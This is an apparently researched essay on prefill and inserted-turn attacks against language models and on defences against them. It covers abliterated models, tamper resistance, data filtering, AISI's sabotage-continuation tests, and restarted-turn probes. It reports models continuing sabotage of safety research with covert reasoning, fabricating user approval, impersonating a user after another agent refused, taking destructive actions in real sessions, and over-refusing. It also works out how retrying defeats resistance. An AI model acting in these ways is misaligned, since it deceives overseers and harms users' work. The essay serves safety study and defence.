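10a Labs provides some evidence that convenience matters. It found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that use or recommend altered models. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to speed up in mid-2025, several months before the one-command tool multiplied the supply of altered models. The faster growth coincided with improvements in Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. About 43 percent of the projects mention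 Ollama in their instructions, and 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the projects use a single family of altered models, which Ollama offers by default.

If programmers choose models because they install with one command, casual users are probably at least as sensitive to effort. But the evidence is indirect. Interest in all kinds of open models was growing during the same months, and so was the use of AI to write software, which makes new projects easier to start. The company also used a single language model to classify the projects and didn't check its accuracy against human judgement. The model classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious and the rest as usable for good or ill.

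Even if small barriers do work, this one may not. The same figures show that an altered model is now about as easy to install as any other. Prefilling takes more understanding, because the user has to know that a model's turn can begin with text the model didn't write, and how to insert that text. Casual users are therefore more likely to try an altered model first, and training against prefills wouldn't slow them down. Counting the projects that prefill unaltered models would help settle this, but 10a Labs looked only for altered ones.

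Given these findings, a site like Hugging Face could probably add more inconvenience by acting on a few large redistributors than a developer could by training against prefills. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies, while more than a thousand publishers made the altered models. Copies already in circulation would remain.

### Defences that cover more than prefilling

If attackers always move to the next easiest route, as the objection assumes, developers should look for defences that make several routes harder at once.

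One approach, tamper resistance, trains a model so that its refusals survive later changes to its weights. Because an attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model without the loss that protects the first tokens, tamper-resistant training usually simulates an attack. At each step, the developer makes a temporary copy of the model, attacks the copy, and adjusts the original so that a copy attacked this way would still refuse.

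Defences against such retraining have mostly failed so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. For every model, the worst attack produced answers that scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The most effective defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before any attack, it cut the model's score on the knowledge and reasoning test from about 0.45 to 0.18, so few people would want to use the model.

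Abliteration may be somewhat easier to resist than fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 1B to give harmful answers a low probability even after abliteration. The success rate of abliteration fell from 93 to 49 percent, and that of their generic prefill fell from 20 to 5 percent. The drop for prefilling makes sense because the training lowered the probability of harmful answers throughout, not just at the start. A developer working on the more serious threat might therefore also get some resistance to prefilling. However, the trained model refused 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none, and fine-tuning remained as effective as before on a larger Llama model trained the same way.

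The other approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. A prefill, an edit to the weights and a short fine-tuning run all bring out what a model has already learned. If it never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, none of them will draw a useful answer from it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing biology documents that could help with weapons. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as earlier defences had lasted. Filtering bears on the argument that attackers take the easiest route, because it makes prefilling, abliteration and fine-tuning all harder.

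The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such information. An attacker could also put the information in a prefill, but would have to find it first.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when developers remove whole areas of science or engineering. It does little to change a model's general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model needs no specialist knowledge to write a threatening message or a convincing scam, so for harms like these, developers of open models still have to rely on refusals that anyone can remove.

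## The case that agents need to resist inserted turns

In the cases so far, someone writes text into the model's turn to get a harmful answer. When a model works as an agent, harmful text can end up in its turns even when nobody is attacking the model. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the record of its earlier steps before taking the next one. That record may contain the agent's own mistakes, another model's work, or turns that somebody has changed.

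Supporters of training agents against inserted turns argue that an agent should stop when its record shows it doing something harmful, regardless of how that action got into the record. Rejecting unfinished answers doesn't help, because the harmful turns are already complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most detailed case, based on a test in which Claude Mythos 5 sometimes continued sabotage that it hadn't started.

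### What an agent reads before each step

Let $s$ be the instructions, $a_i$ the model's $i$-th turn, including any commands it gives to tools, and $o_i$ the result that comes back. The model draws its next turn from

$$a_t \sim P_M(\cdot \mid s, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

At an agent's hundredth step, the model reads up to 99 earlier turns attributed to it, and a bad turn can influence everything that follows.

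The simplest source of a bad turn is the agent's own mistake. Anthropic monitors its internal use of new models, and in one case Mythos 5 made up a user message approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. The false approval remained in the record. Such fabrications appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses, but a company that runs agents all day produces so many responses that some could still contain them.

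Another model may also have written the earlier turns. When a classifier stops Claude Fable 5.1, a different Claude model takes over. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 as a browser agent, Opus 4.8 took over in 11 percent of attempts and Opus 5 in 5 percent. The replacement presumably receives the turns Fable wrote, each of which is a full-turn prefill for it.

Agents also write instructions for one another, sometimes dishonestly. In a case Anthropic describes, Fable 5.1 asked a second agent to post a code review under the user's name. The second agent refused because a message from another agent isn't the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent with an instruction falsely attributed to the user, and a safeguard blocked the command. The false text was meant for the new agent's instructions, not its own turns, but the case shows that an agent can't always trust what other agents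 put in its record.

Finally, someone may have altered the record on purpose. Developers can still supply invented assistant turns in most conversations with Claude, and an intruder who broke into the system that stores an agent's sessions could do the same.

Unlike a prefill, an agent's own mistake isn't inserted by anyone, but the tokens don't indicate who wrote them. Researchers can therefore use prefills to study how an agent would behave after a mistake it rarely makes.

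### Why this isn't prompt injection

Prompt injection also puts hostile text into an agent's input, but it changes some $o_i$ in the formula above, while an inserted turn changes some $a_i$. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. An agent asked to summarise the inbox reads the hidden text in a tool result and may obey it.

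A developer can teach a model that instructions in a tool result, such as a stranger's email, carry no authority because they don't come from the user. The same rule wouldn't work for the model's own turns. An agent needs those turns to know what it has already done and why, and if it ignored them, it would repeat finished work or lose track of the task. It has to judge whether to continue the conduct they record, which is harder than ignoring a whole category of text.

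The safeguards differ too. In its agent products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results for anything that looks like an injected instruction, but these probes wouldn't examine an inserted assistant turn. A classifier that blocks dangerous commands before they run could still catch one prompted by an inserted turn, because it checks the agent's next action.

Models that resist prompt injections well don't necessarily resist inserted turns. Anthropic had an automated attacker try prompt injections against coding agents, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.45 percent of attempts on Mythos 5 and 7.03 percent on Opus 4.8, yet inserted turns swayed Mythos 5 more easily. Of two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injections better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, in a public contest (0.19 percent worked, compared with 1.41 percent), but Anthropic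 found that Sonnet 5 was more susceptible to prefill.

These comparisons depend on the attacker and the setting. In the browser tests, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally vulnerable to prompt injection, at 29.7 and 31.5 percent. Still, a developer can't assume that training against hostile tool results will also protect the model from a hostile record of its own actions.

### How Anthropic measures full-turn prefill

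Anthropic tests each new Claude model with an automated behavioral audit. For Mythos 5, it ran about 2,900 sessions based on about 1,450 mostly handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model tries to draw concerning behavior out of the target model. The investigator can write the system prompt and the user's messages, invent tools and their results, and insert turns that appear to come from the target. It can also rewind the conversation to try something else, so one session can contain dozens of conversations.

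Two investigator models each ran every scenario. One was a version of Opus 4.8 trained to help without refusing, which Anthropic expected to be especially good at eliciting misuse with harmful prefills. The other was Mythos 5 itself, which is good at imitating ordinary users. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, then scored the sessions from 1 to 10 on several dozen measures.

One of these measures, full-turn prefill susceptibility, covers concerning behaviour after the investigator inserts harmful turns written in the target's voice. The judge scores it only in sessions where the investigator used prefill.

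| Model | Full-turn prefill susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About the same as Sonnet 4.6, worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Worse than Sonnet 4.6, but low in absolute terms |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | No significant worsening |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Not among the key findings |

The rows come from separate audits, so they don't form a single ranking. Anthropic used a stronger investigator for Sonnet 5 and couldn't rerun Mythos 5, which was unavailable at the time, so the two models' scores aren't comparable. For Opus 5, Anthropic expanded the audit to about 3,200 sessions and used Mythos 5 as the judge. It reports that Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on almost all the core measures, and prefill isn't among the exceptions it lists.

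As Anthropic says, the scores are only useful for comparing models, because their level depends on which scenarios are on the list. Even the comparisons are rough, because the investigator chooses what to insert and can escalate when a model resists, so two models may face quite different inserted turns. But Mythos 5 was about as open to misuse overall as Opus 4.8, so its worse prefill score probably reflects a specific weakness to prefills rather than a general willingness to cooperate.

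The audit also included scenarios that began with real sessions from Anthropic's internal use, 86 for Mythos 5 and 163 for Opus 5. The sessions were chosen because they gave the model a good opportunity to undermine the company or its safety work. These scenarios are closer to an agent's real work than an invented history is, but Anthropic doesn't report separate results for them.

### Restarting real sessions that turned destructive

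A separate test by Anthropic used only real sessions. The researchers searched internal sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, for cases where a Claude model had done damage without permission or against instructions. The damage included deleting files, changing live databases and bypassing checks on code changes. They cut each session off just before the damage and had several models continue from there.

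Each model could take up to eight more actions, because in earlier trials fewer than 2 percent of runs did their first damage after the eighth. If the model asked to read a file that had been read in the original session, the researchers gave it the real file. For any other command, Opus 4.7 made up a plausible result based on a long description of the original environment. Opus 4.7 also rated how destructive the model's actions were, without seeing the model's reasoning.

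A model tends to do more damage when it continues its own old sessions, because the researchers picked sessions in which that model had done damage. To correct for this bias, they collected sessions from several Claude models, tested every model on each set, and averaged the results.

Mythos 5 was about as likely to do damage as Mythos Preview, but its damage tended to reach further, for instance into shared databases and not just local code. It did damage and bypassed protections more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this an apparent regression, but says destructive behaviour remained rare, with 1 to 2 percent of sessions flagged.

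The researchers stopped each session before the damage occurred, so most of the inserted turns in this test were ordinary work. The test therefore measures how a model behaves in a risky situation that another model created. It doesn't show whether a model that finds damage in its record will stop.

### AISI's continuation test

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the threat behind AISI's sabotage tests. An AI company uses a model as a research assistant, and the model secretly sabotages work on safety, security or alignment, which makes current and future models more dangerous. To test for this, AISI gave the model a record in which it was already undermining AI safety research, then watched what it did next.

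In the case study's scenarios, the researchers ask the model to help monitor, change or improve an AI model. They vary whether the purpose is safety or something ordinary, such as better mathematics, and whether the model being changed is the one doing the work. This lets them check whether a model behaves worse when the research could lead to its replacement.

AISI ran two versions of the test on Mythos 5. In the unprompted version, the model started the research task with no record of sabotage, and it never sabotaged the research. In the continuation version, its record already contained sabotage, and it actively continued the sabotage in 14 percent of cases. The continuation rate was 2 percent for Mythos Preview and 1 percent for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, according to an AISI statement that Anthropic published in full.

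AISI also checked whether the models hid what they were doing, using only cases in which the model continued the sabotage and the inserted record included some reasoning. In 69 percent of these, Mythos 5's reasoning didn't match what it told the user, which AISI treats as a sign of covert behaviour. The figure was 68 percent for Mythos Preview, 15 percent for Opus 4.7 and zero for Opus 4.8, but these three models rarely continued the sabotage, so their percentages probably rest on few cases. When there is such a mismatch, an overseer who sees only the model's messages and actions could miss the sabotage.

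### Why continuing matters if the model never starts

AISI acknowledges that a model may never meet such a record in real use. It gives three reasons to care about the result anyway.

Its first concern is that a model may tend to continue misconduct once it has started, which would turn a brief lapse into a lasting problem. An agent might start by accident, for example because it misunderstood the user's intentions and only later has enough information to see the mistake. A small violation could also grow into a larger one, or an unusual context could change the model's persona.

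Suppose, for illustration, that agents carry out a million research tasks and one in 10,000 starts to go wrong, giving 100 bad starts. If agents continue from these bad starts at the rate AISI measured for Mythos 5, 14 turn into sustained sabotage. At the rate for Opus 4.8, only one does.

AISI also worries about spread. One misaligned instance of a model could write text into the turns of other instances and so bring them round to the same behaviour, much as a human attacker uses a prefill. Let $m$ be the number of new instances that receive a corrupted record from each corrupted one, and $c$ the chance that an instance continues. After $g$ rounds of handing over, the expected number of corrupted instances in that round is

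$$(mc)^g$$

If $mc$ is below 1, the problem dies out. It grows if each corrupted instance passes its record to eight or more others when $c$ is 14 percent, or to more than 100 when $c$ is 1 percent. Real systems are more complicated, and AISI didn't test chains of agents, but the calculation shows why even a modest rate could matter for a company that runs many copies of one model.

Bad conduct might also spread without inserted turns, if agents copy what their teammates do. Training a model to resist prefill wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

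AISI's last and most speculative reason is that a model which continues sabotage may also be more likely to start something similar in another setting. AISI says it is unclear whether this link exists, and its results don't show one, since Mythos 5 never started any sabotage in the unprompted version.

### How worried to be about the result

Anthropic accepts that its own tests and AISI's both found Mythos 5 more likely to continue misconduct, but writes that it doesn't consider this "fully novel or actively dangerous".

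The description "not fully novel" fits the audit, in which Sonnet 4.6 scored about as badly on inserted turns. The much older Opus 4 also gave harmful advice about a quarter of the time after a long invented history. The description fits AISI's test less well, because no other model in that test continued more than 2 percent of the time. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* treats the result as a safety regression and presents such regressions as an industry-wide problem.

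The description "not actively dangerous" has more support. Mythos 5 never initiated sabotage in AISI's tests, and Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no openly malicious actions or long-running deception. In the audit, Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on most measures of misconduct that a model starts on its own. To exploit the weakness, outsiders would need to control the agent's record, and anyone with that much access could often do damage more directly.

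The result may also be a side effect of other changes. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of its findings, with access to much of the company's internal discussion. The review listed prefill susceptibility among the ways Mythos 5 had become worse, and added that staff had expected some of these, without specifying which, as a result of choices that improved the model elsewhere. A language model's review is weak evidence, though Anthropic found it broadly reasonable.

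AISI acknowledges that it tested a limited set of scenarios, all about sabotaging research, so the results may not apply to other kinds of misconduct. It also notes that all the models could tell its tests from real use when asked to, and that they may act on such a suspicion without mentioning it. A model with a low rate of misconduct could therefore be behaving well because it has recognised the test.

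### The repeat with Opus 5

AISI repeated the test for Opus 5 in July 2026 and ran the earlier models again. These are the results in the statement that Anthropic published:

| Model | Continued the sabotage | Partly refused safety research | Told tests from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 7.2% | 88% |
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 7.7% | 84% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 18.1% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 9.4% | 86% |
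| Opus 5 | 0.1% | 11.1% | 95% |

The second column of results shows how often a model held back some of its help with legitimate safety research. The last column comes from the unprompted version of the test. AISI showed each model a real session and an imitation side by side and asked which was which.

The figures for continuing sabotage hardly changed between the two runs. This makes the Mythos 5 finding more reliable, especially because AISI tested a pre-release version in the first run and the released version in the second. Other figures changed more, such as partial refusals by Mythos Preview, which fell from 14.6 to 7.7 percent. The figures on hidden misconduct changed so much that AISI must have counted differently, so they aren't comparable with those from June.

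Opus 5 continued the sabotage in only 2 of 1,482 cases. If AISI ran as many cases on the other two models, Opus 4.8 continued in about 12 and Mythos 5 in about 200. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is probably real but rests on small numbers, while the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is beyond doubt.

Opus 5 was also the best at telling tests from real use, which might partly explain its low rate. But Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally good at this, and one continued the sabotage 17 times as often as the other. That ability can't explain the difference, though they may have differed in how readily they acted on recognising a test.

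The repeat suggests that a developer can get the rate very low in a capable agent. Anthropic doesn't say whether the improvement came from training Opus 5 to abandon misconduct in its record or from better alignment in general. Its system cards for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no section on AISI's continuation test, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 still has the weakness of Mythos 5.

Teams of agents remain the least tested case. When Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the Opus 5 findings, it pointed out that Anthropic had barely covered models that direct other agents, and that early internal measurements suggested Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without checking them. In September, Anthropic wrote that its audit still covered multi-agent scenarios and very long tasks only thinly. A bad record would have the most opportunity to spread or persist in these settings.

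### What resistance might cost an agent

An agent often has to take over from another model, continue after a summary has replaced its old turns, or finish work it started badly. If it is so suspicious of its record that it treats each of these as an attack, users lose the benefit of a long-running agent.

Anthropic says employees who tried Sonnet 5 before its release complained that it was oversensitive to suspected prompt injections. The same could happen with inserted turns, particularly if developers trained models to look for signs of tampering. Wang and colleagues found that noticing an insertion and resisting it are separate abilities. It is probably more useful to teach agents to stop harmful conduct, whoever began it, and then tell the user.

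AISI's figures suggest that resisting inserted turns needn't make a model less helpful. Mythos Preview partly refused safety research almost as rarely as Mythos 5, but continued the sabotage only an eighth as often. Opus 5 partly refused somewhat more often than either. The figures cover five models from one company, so they show only that a model can be both resistant and helpful, and partial refusals of safety research are a narrow measure of helpfulness.

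A provider could instead rely on the classifier that checks commands before they run, which stopped Fable 5.1 from impersonating the user. It works best on actions that look dangerous by themselves, such as deleting a database. A sabotaged experiment may consist of ordinary commands, with the harm in a badly chosen dataset or a quietly weakened test. A classifier would have to understand the research to catch that, and the agent doing the work is usually better placed to recognise it.

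## Whether training can make the resistance hold

Deeper safety training is a sensible goal only if developers can get it to work. Researchers have published many methods, and nearly all lower the success rate of prefill attacks in the researchers' own tests, some almost to zero. The value of those results depends on what the attacker does after the model refuses, because someone who can prefill an answer once can usually do it again.

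### How often a model has to turn back

Suppose a harmful answer has $n$ sentences and the model turns back at each one with probability $r$. The whole answer survives with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

If a model has a probability $r = 0.1$ of stopping at each of $n = 20$ points in a harmful answer, and these chances are independent, it will complete the answer about 12 percent of the time, so it would stop most harmful answers of that length.

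But an attacker who can prefill doesn't have to accept a refusal. They can discard it and have the model continue again from the same point. If the attacker allows $m$ tries at each sentence, a sentence stops them only when all $m$ tries fail, so the answer survives with probability

$$(1-r^m)^n$$

With $r$ at 0.1, two tries per sentence raise the survival rate from 12 to 82 percent. To keep it down to 1 percent for a 20-sentence answer, the model needs these values of $r$:

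| Tries per sentence | Required $r$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.984 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 |

An attacker with no limit on tries always succeeds eventually, so the remaining question is how many tries that takes. Suppose the answer has $n$ sentences and the model resists at each one with probability $r$. On average, an attacker who can resume from the last good sentence needs to generate $n/(1-r)$ sentences, while one who has to start over each time needs $1/(1-r)^n$ attempts at the whole answer.

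| $r$ | Attempts at the whole answer, if the attacker must start again | Sentences, if the attacker can resume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.5 | about 1 million | 40 |
| 0.9 | $10^{20}$ | 200 |
| 0.99 | $10^{40}$ | 2,000 |

Moderate resistance is therefore worth a great deal behind an interface that rejects prefills, and very little where the attacker can resume.

All of this assumes that $r$ is the same at every sentence and that each try is independent. Real models depart from these assumptions in ways that can make an attack harder or easier. A model may refuse some requests every time, which makes retries less useful. But harmful text already in the answer makes further harmful text more likely, so $r$ may fall as the answer grows.

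Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a copy of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had been through the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model turned back within the next 50 tokens for 47 to 61 percent of requests, depending on the test set. If 50 tokens make about two sentences, $r$ is roughly one third. By the formulas above, the model would then finish a 20-sentence answer about once in 3,300 attempts from the beginning, but an attacker who could resume would need it to generate only about 30 sentences in total.

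### When the attacker chooses the tokens

Someone running the weights can choose each token instead of relying on the software's random picks. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, shows that an attacker who chooses less likely tokens can still extract harmful content from models with recovery training.

To see why the training leaves this gap, suppose that after a harmful opening, the trained model gives 97 percent probability to a token that starts a refusal and 2 percent to one that continues the harmful answer. The training loss for the refusal token is $-\ln 0.97$, or about 0.03, so further training can reduce it only slightly. But the harmful token is still the second most likely, and an attacker can pick it every time, even though ordinary sampling would pick it only one time in fifty.

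The paper therefore proposes that training should also get the order of the tokens right, so that harmful continuations drop far down the list. Its method works on attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much to draw on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. In outline, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{refusal}} + \lambda A$$

where $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the loss from recovery training, $A$ measures the attention that goes to the harmful prefill, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A model that pays little attention to the prefill has to base its prediction mostly on the request, which it would normally refuse. This should weaken harmful continuations generally, and not just push them into second place.

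The attention penalty reduced the average StrongREJECT score under the token-choosing attack by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open models. StrongREJECT rates how well an answer serves a harmful request. The ratio doesn't show how much harm remains, since a fall from 0.94 to 0.20 and a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 would both be reductions by a factor of 4.7.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) offers separate evidence that attention matters. In small open models under a prefill attack, the researchers cut early attention links from the response back to the inserted text. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 percent, compared with 1 percent when they cut a similar amount of attention elsewhere. The effect was much stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The models still failed to refuse about three quarters of the harmful requests, so cutting these links removed only part of the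 prefill's influence.

### Training in order of difficulty

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got deeper resistance without training on interrupted answers at all. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that shows the model a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$ to the same request $x$. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

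where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy of the model and $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to it. Ordinary DPO presents the pairs in random order. The staged version has four steps:

1. Let the model answer each request before safety training, and measure how similar its answer is to the safe one and to the unsafe one. The closer it is to the safe answer by comparison, the easier the pair.
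2. Sort all pairs from easy to hard and split them into three equal groups, one for each stage.
3. Within a stage, draw examples from the easiest part of the group and gradually widen the pool. A quarter of the way through, the pool holds the easiest half of the group. Halfway through, it holds about 71 percent.
4. After each stage, make the trained model the new reference.

The last step, changing the reference, probably matters because the loss flattens once the model's preference for the safe answer is clearly stronger than the reference's. A new reference lets the model keep learning in the next stage. In the training curves, the gap between safe and unsafe answers jumped each time the reference changed.

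The researchers used 8- and 9-billion-parameter models from which other people had removed the safety training. They then ran 400 prefill attacks that each supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer:

| Model | No safety training | Ordinary DPO | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

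The training made the models only slightly less useful. Their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with ordinary DPO. They refused about 1 percent or less of the questions in XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous.

The protection also extended further into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, staged training lowered the average log-probability per token by 9.0, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO. This is possible because DPO trains on the whole text of the unsafe answer.

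The remaining success rates are high for an attacker who can try again. At 23.5 percent per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 74 percent of the time. Most of the evidence also concerns models that had to learn safety from scratch. When Kumar and colleagues trained the ordinary releases of the same models, which already refused most harmful requests, safety on plain requests stayed the same or improved slightly.

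### Training the model to answer as if the prefill weren't there

The lowest figures for training that changes the weights come from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They first recorded the probabilities that the original model gives to its first answer token when nobody has inserted anything. They then trained the model to produce the same probabilities at every position along a harmful prefill. With $p$ for the recorded probabilities and $q_t$ for the trained model's probabilities at position $t$ of a $k$-token prefill, the main part of the loss is

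$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_t)$$

The researchers also tried training the model to keep its internal activity while processing the request the same with or without an attack. This can't work for prefills, because a language model processes text in order and the request comes before the prefill. The activity is already the same, so the training has nothing to correct.

They measured how much a prefill raised the rate of harmful compliance on 50 requests from outside the training set:

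| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 36% |
| Match the first-token probabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Match attention | 46% | 36% |
| Match overall internal activity | 50% | 80% |

Llama's MMLU score fell only from 59.4 to 58.6 percent with the successful method. But 50 requests are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from one of a few percent, and MMLU doesn't measure whether the model now refuses more harmless questions.

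This method might also do better than recovery training against an attacker who chooses tokens, because it copies a whole set of probabilities and not just one correct token. However, the KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that are unlikely under $p$, so the ranking of those tokens could still favour harmful ones. Gautam and colleagues tested only fixed prefills, so their results don't settle this.

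Methods aimed at jailbreaks in general have had mixed results against prefills. The training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6 to 21.7 percent across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, but attacks on Llama3-8B still succeeded 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes a method that randomly removes the model's refusal signal during training, at different layers and points in the answer, so that the model learns to rebuild it. Across four model families and six kinds of attack, including prefills, success rates fell by about 95 percent. The difference between these results suggests that a developer shouldn't assume general jailbreak training protects a particular model against prefills without testing it.

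### Starting the assistant's turn again

Any-Depth Alignment interrupts the model while it is writing, without changing its weights, by inserting the special markers that open an assistant turn. During safety training, refusals usually come straight after these markers. Zhang and colleagues found that when they inserted the markers partway through a harmful answer, the model often refused, as though it were starting a new answer. In effect, the method turns a partial-turn prefill into something more like a full-turn prefill, which is usually easier to resist.

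The first version checks what the model writes next:

1. Pause at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens.
2. Make a temporary copy of the conversation and add the markers that open an assistant turn.
3. Let the model write up to 20 more tokens in the copy.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, show it to the user and stop. Otherwise, delete the copy and carry on with the original answer.

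The second version replaces the extra writing with a linear probe, a simple formula that classifies the answer as harmful or harmless from the model's internal activity at one of the inserted markers. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each model on 600,000 points from harmful and harmless answers. The probes correctly classified more than 99.5 percent of a separate set, and did much better than probes that read the last word of the answer.

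For the attacks, they used harmful answers from a GPT model whose safety training they had undone. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token prefill, over four sets of harmful requests:

| Defence | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless XSTest questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model to judge its own answer | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
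| Separate classifier (Llama Guard 4) | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Restarted turn, checking the text | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Restarted turn, with probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

In the last column, the first two rows count the model's own refusals and the others count only false alarms from the added check, so the column isn't a fair ranking. The probe kept working on prefills of up to 2,500 tokens in all the open models tested. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate classifier needed nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer.

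Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model that Anthropic had trained against prefills. It refused less than 25 percent of the time after a 100-token prefill. Checking the text after a restarted turn raised the refusal rate to over 95 percent, even with a 500-token prefill. They couldn't use the probe, because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to the model's internal activity.

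The probe's near-perfect scores on open models could partly reflect the data used. The harmful examples used to train it and the prefills used to test it came from the same kind of altered GPT model, so it may have learned something about that model's style. A retest in *J-Anchor*, using prefills from an altered Gemma model, makes this less worrying. Without a defence, 500-token prefills succeeded 82 to 94 percent of the time on four open models. With the probe, they succeeded at most 8.9 percent of the time on any set of requests. The text check was less reliable and let through up to 32.7 percent on Qwen3-8B.

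The retest raises more doubt about the cost. Two language models judged how often each defence refused harmless XSTest questions. In each cell, the first figure comes from WildGuard and the second from DeepSeek-Flash:

| Model | No defence | Text check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% / 6.8% | 40.8% / 11.6% | 8.4% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% / 2.8% | 25.6% / 12.4% | 21.2% / 3.2% |
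| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% / 4.4% | 48.0% / 20.4% | 40.8% / 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 18.8% | 60.4% / 12.8% |

The judges may differ on answers that the probe cut off after a helpful start. WildGuard also seems to overcount refusals. On a second set of harmless questions, it classified 22 percent of the undefended Llama model's answers as refusals, while DeepSeek-Flash classified 1 percent that way, so the lower figures are more believable. But the probe also lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on 100 mathematics problems from 92 to 80 percent, probably because it stopped harmless solutions. A provider would need to tune and test the probe for each model before relying on it.

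*J-Anchor*'s own defence restores the model's refusal signal while the model reads the prefill and writes the answer. The researchers tracked two signals through the prefill, one for harm and one for refusal. Both weakened, but by the end the refusal signal had fallen to the level of a harmless conversation, while the harm signal was still detectable. The defence therefore records both signals just before the answer begins. If either is strong, it raises the refusal signal whenever that signal falls below a target based on the record.

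The defence held 500-token prefills to at most 2.5 percent success on three models and 11.5 percent on Qwen3-8B, with little loss in mathematics performance. On XSTest, it raised the refusal rate by at most 6.4 percentage points according to either judge. Its weak point is that it relies on a reading taken before the answer begins. If an attacker also disguises the request so that neither signal is strong, the defence never activates. The code obfuscation that Chua and colleagues studied weakened both signals.

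### What someone running the model can remove

Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor both depend on the software that runs the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who controls that software can switch their method off, and they recommend it for models on a company's own servers. The method doesn't protect a downloaded model unless the user installs it.

The probe is also an output classifier, so its success supports checking outputs more than training the model to resist. The text check is closer to trained resistance because it relies on the model's own refusals and works best on models that already refuse well.

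Recovery training, staged training, the attention penalty and consistency training all change the weights, so the protection stays with the model wherever it runs. But later training can remove it, even by accident. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 50 steps of training on harmless instructions cut a recovery-trained model's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90 to 10 percent. With the probe, the refusal rate was still above 99 percent after 1,000 steps. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models would do better with the probe, as long as the provider controls the software that runs them.

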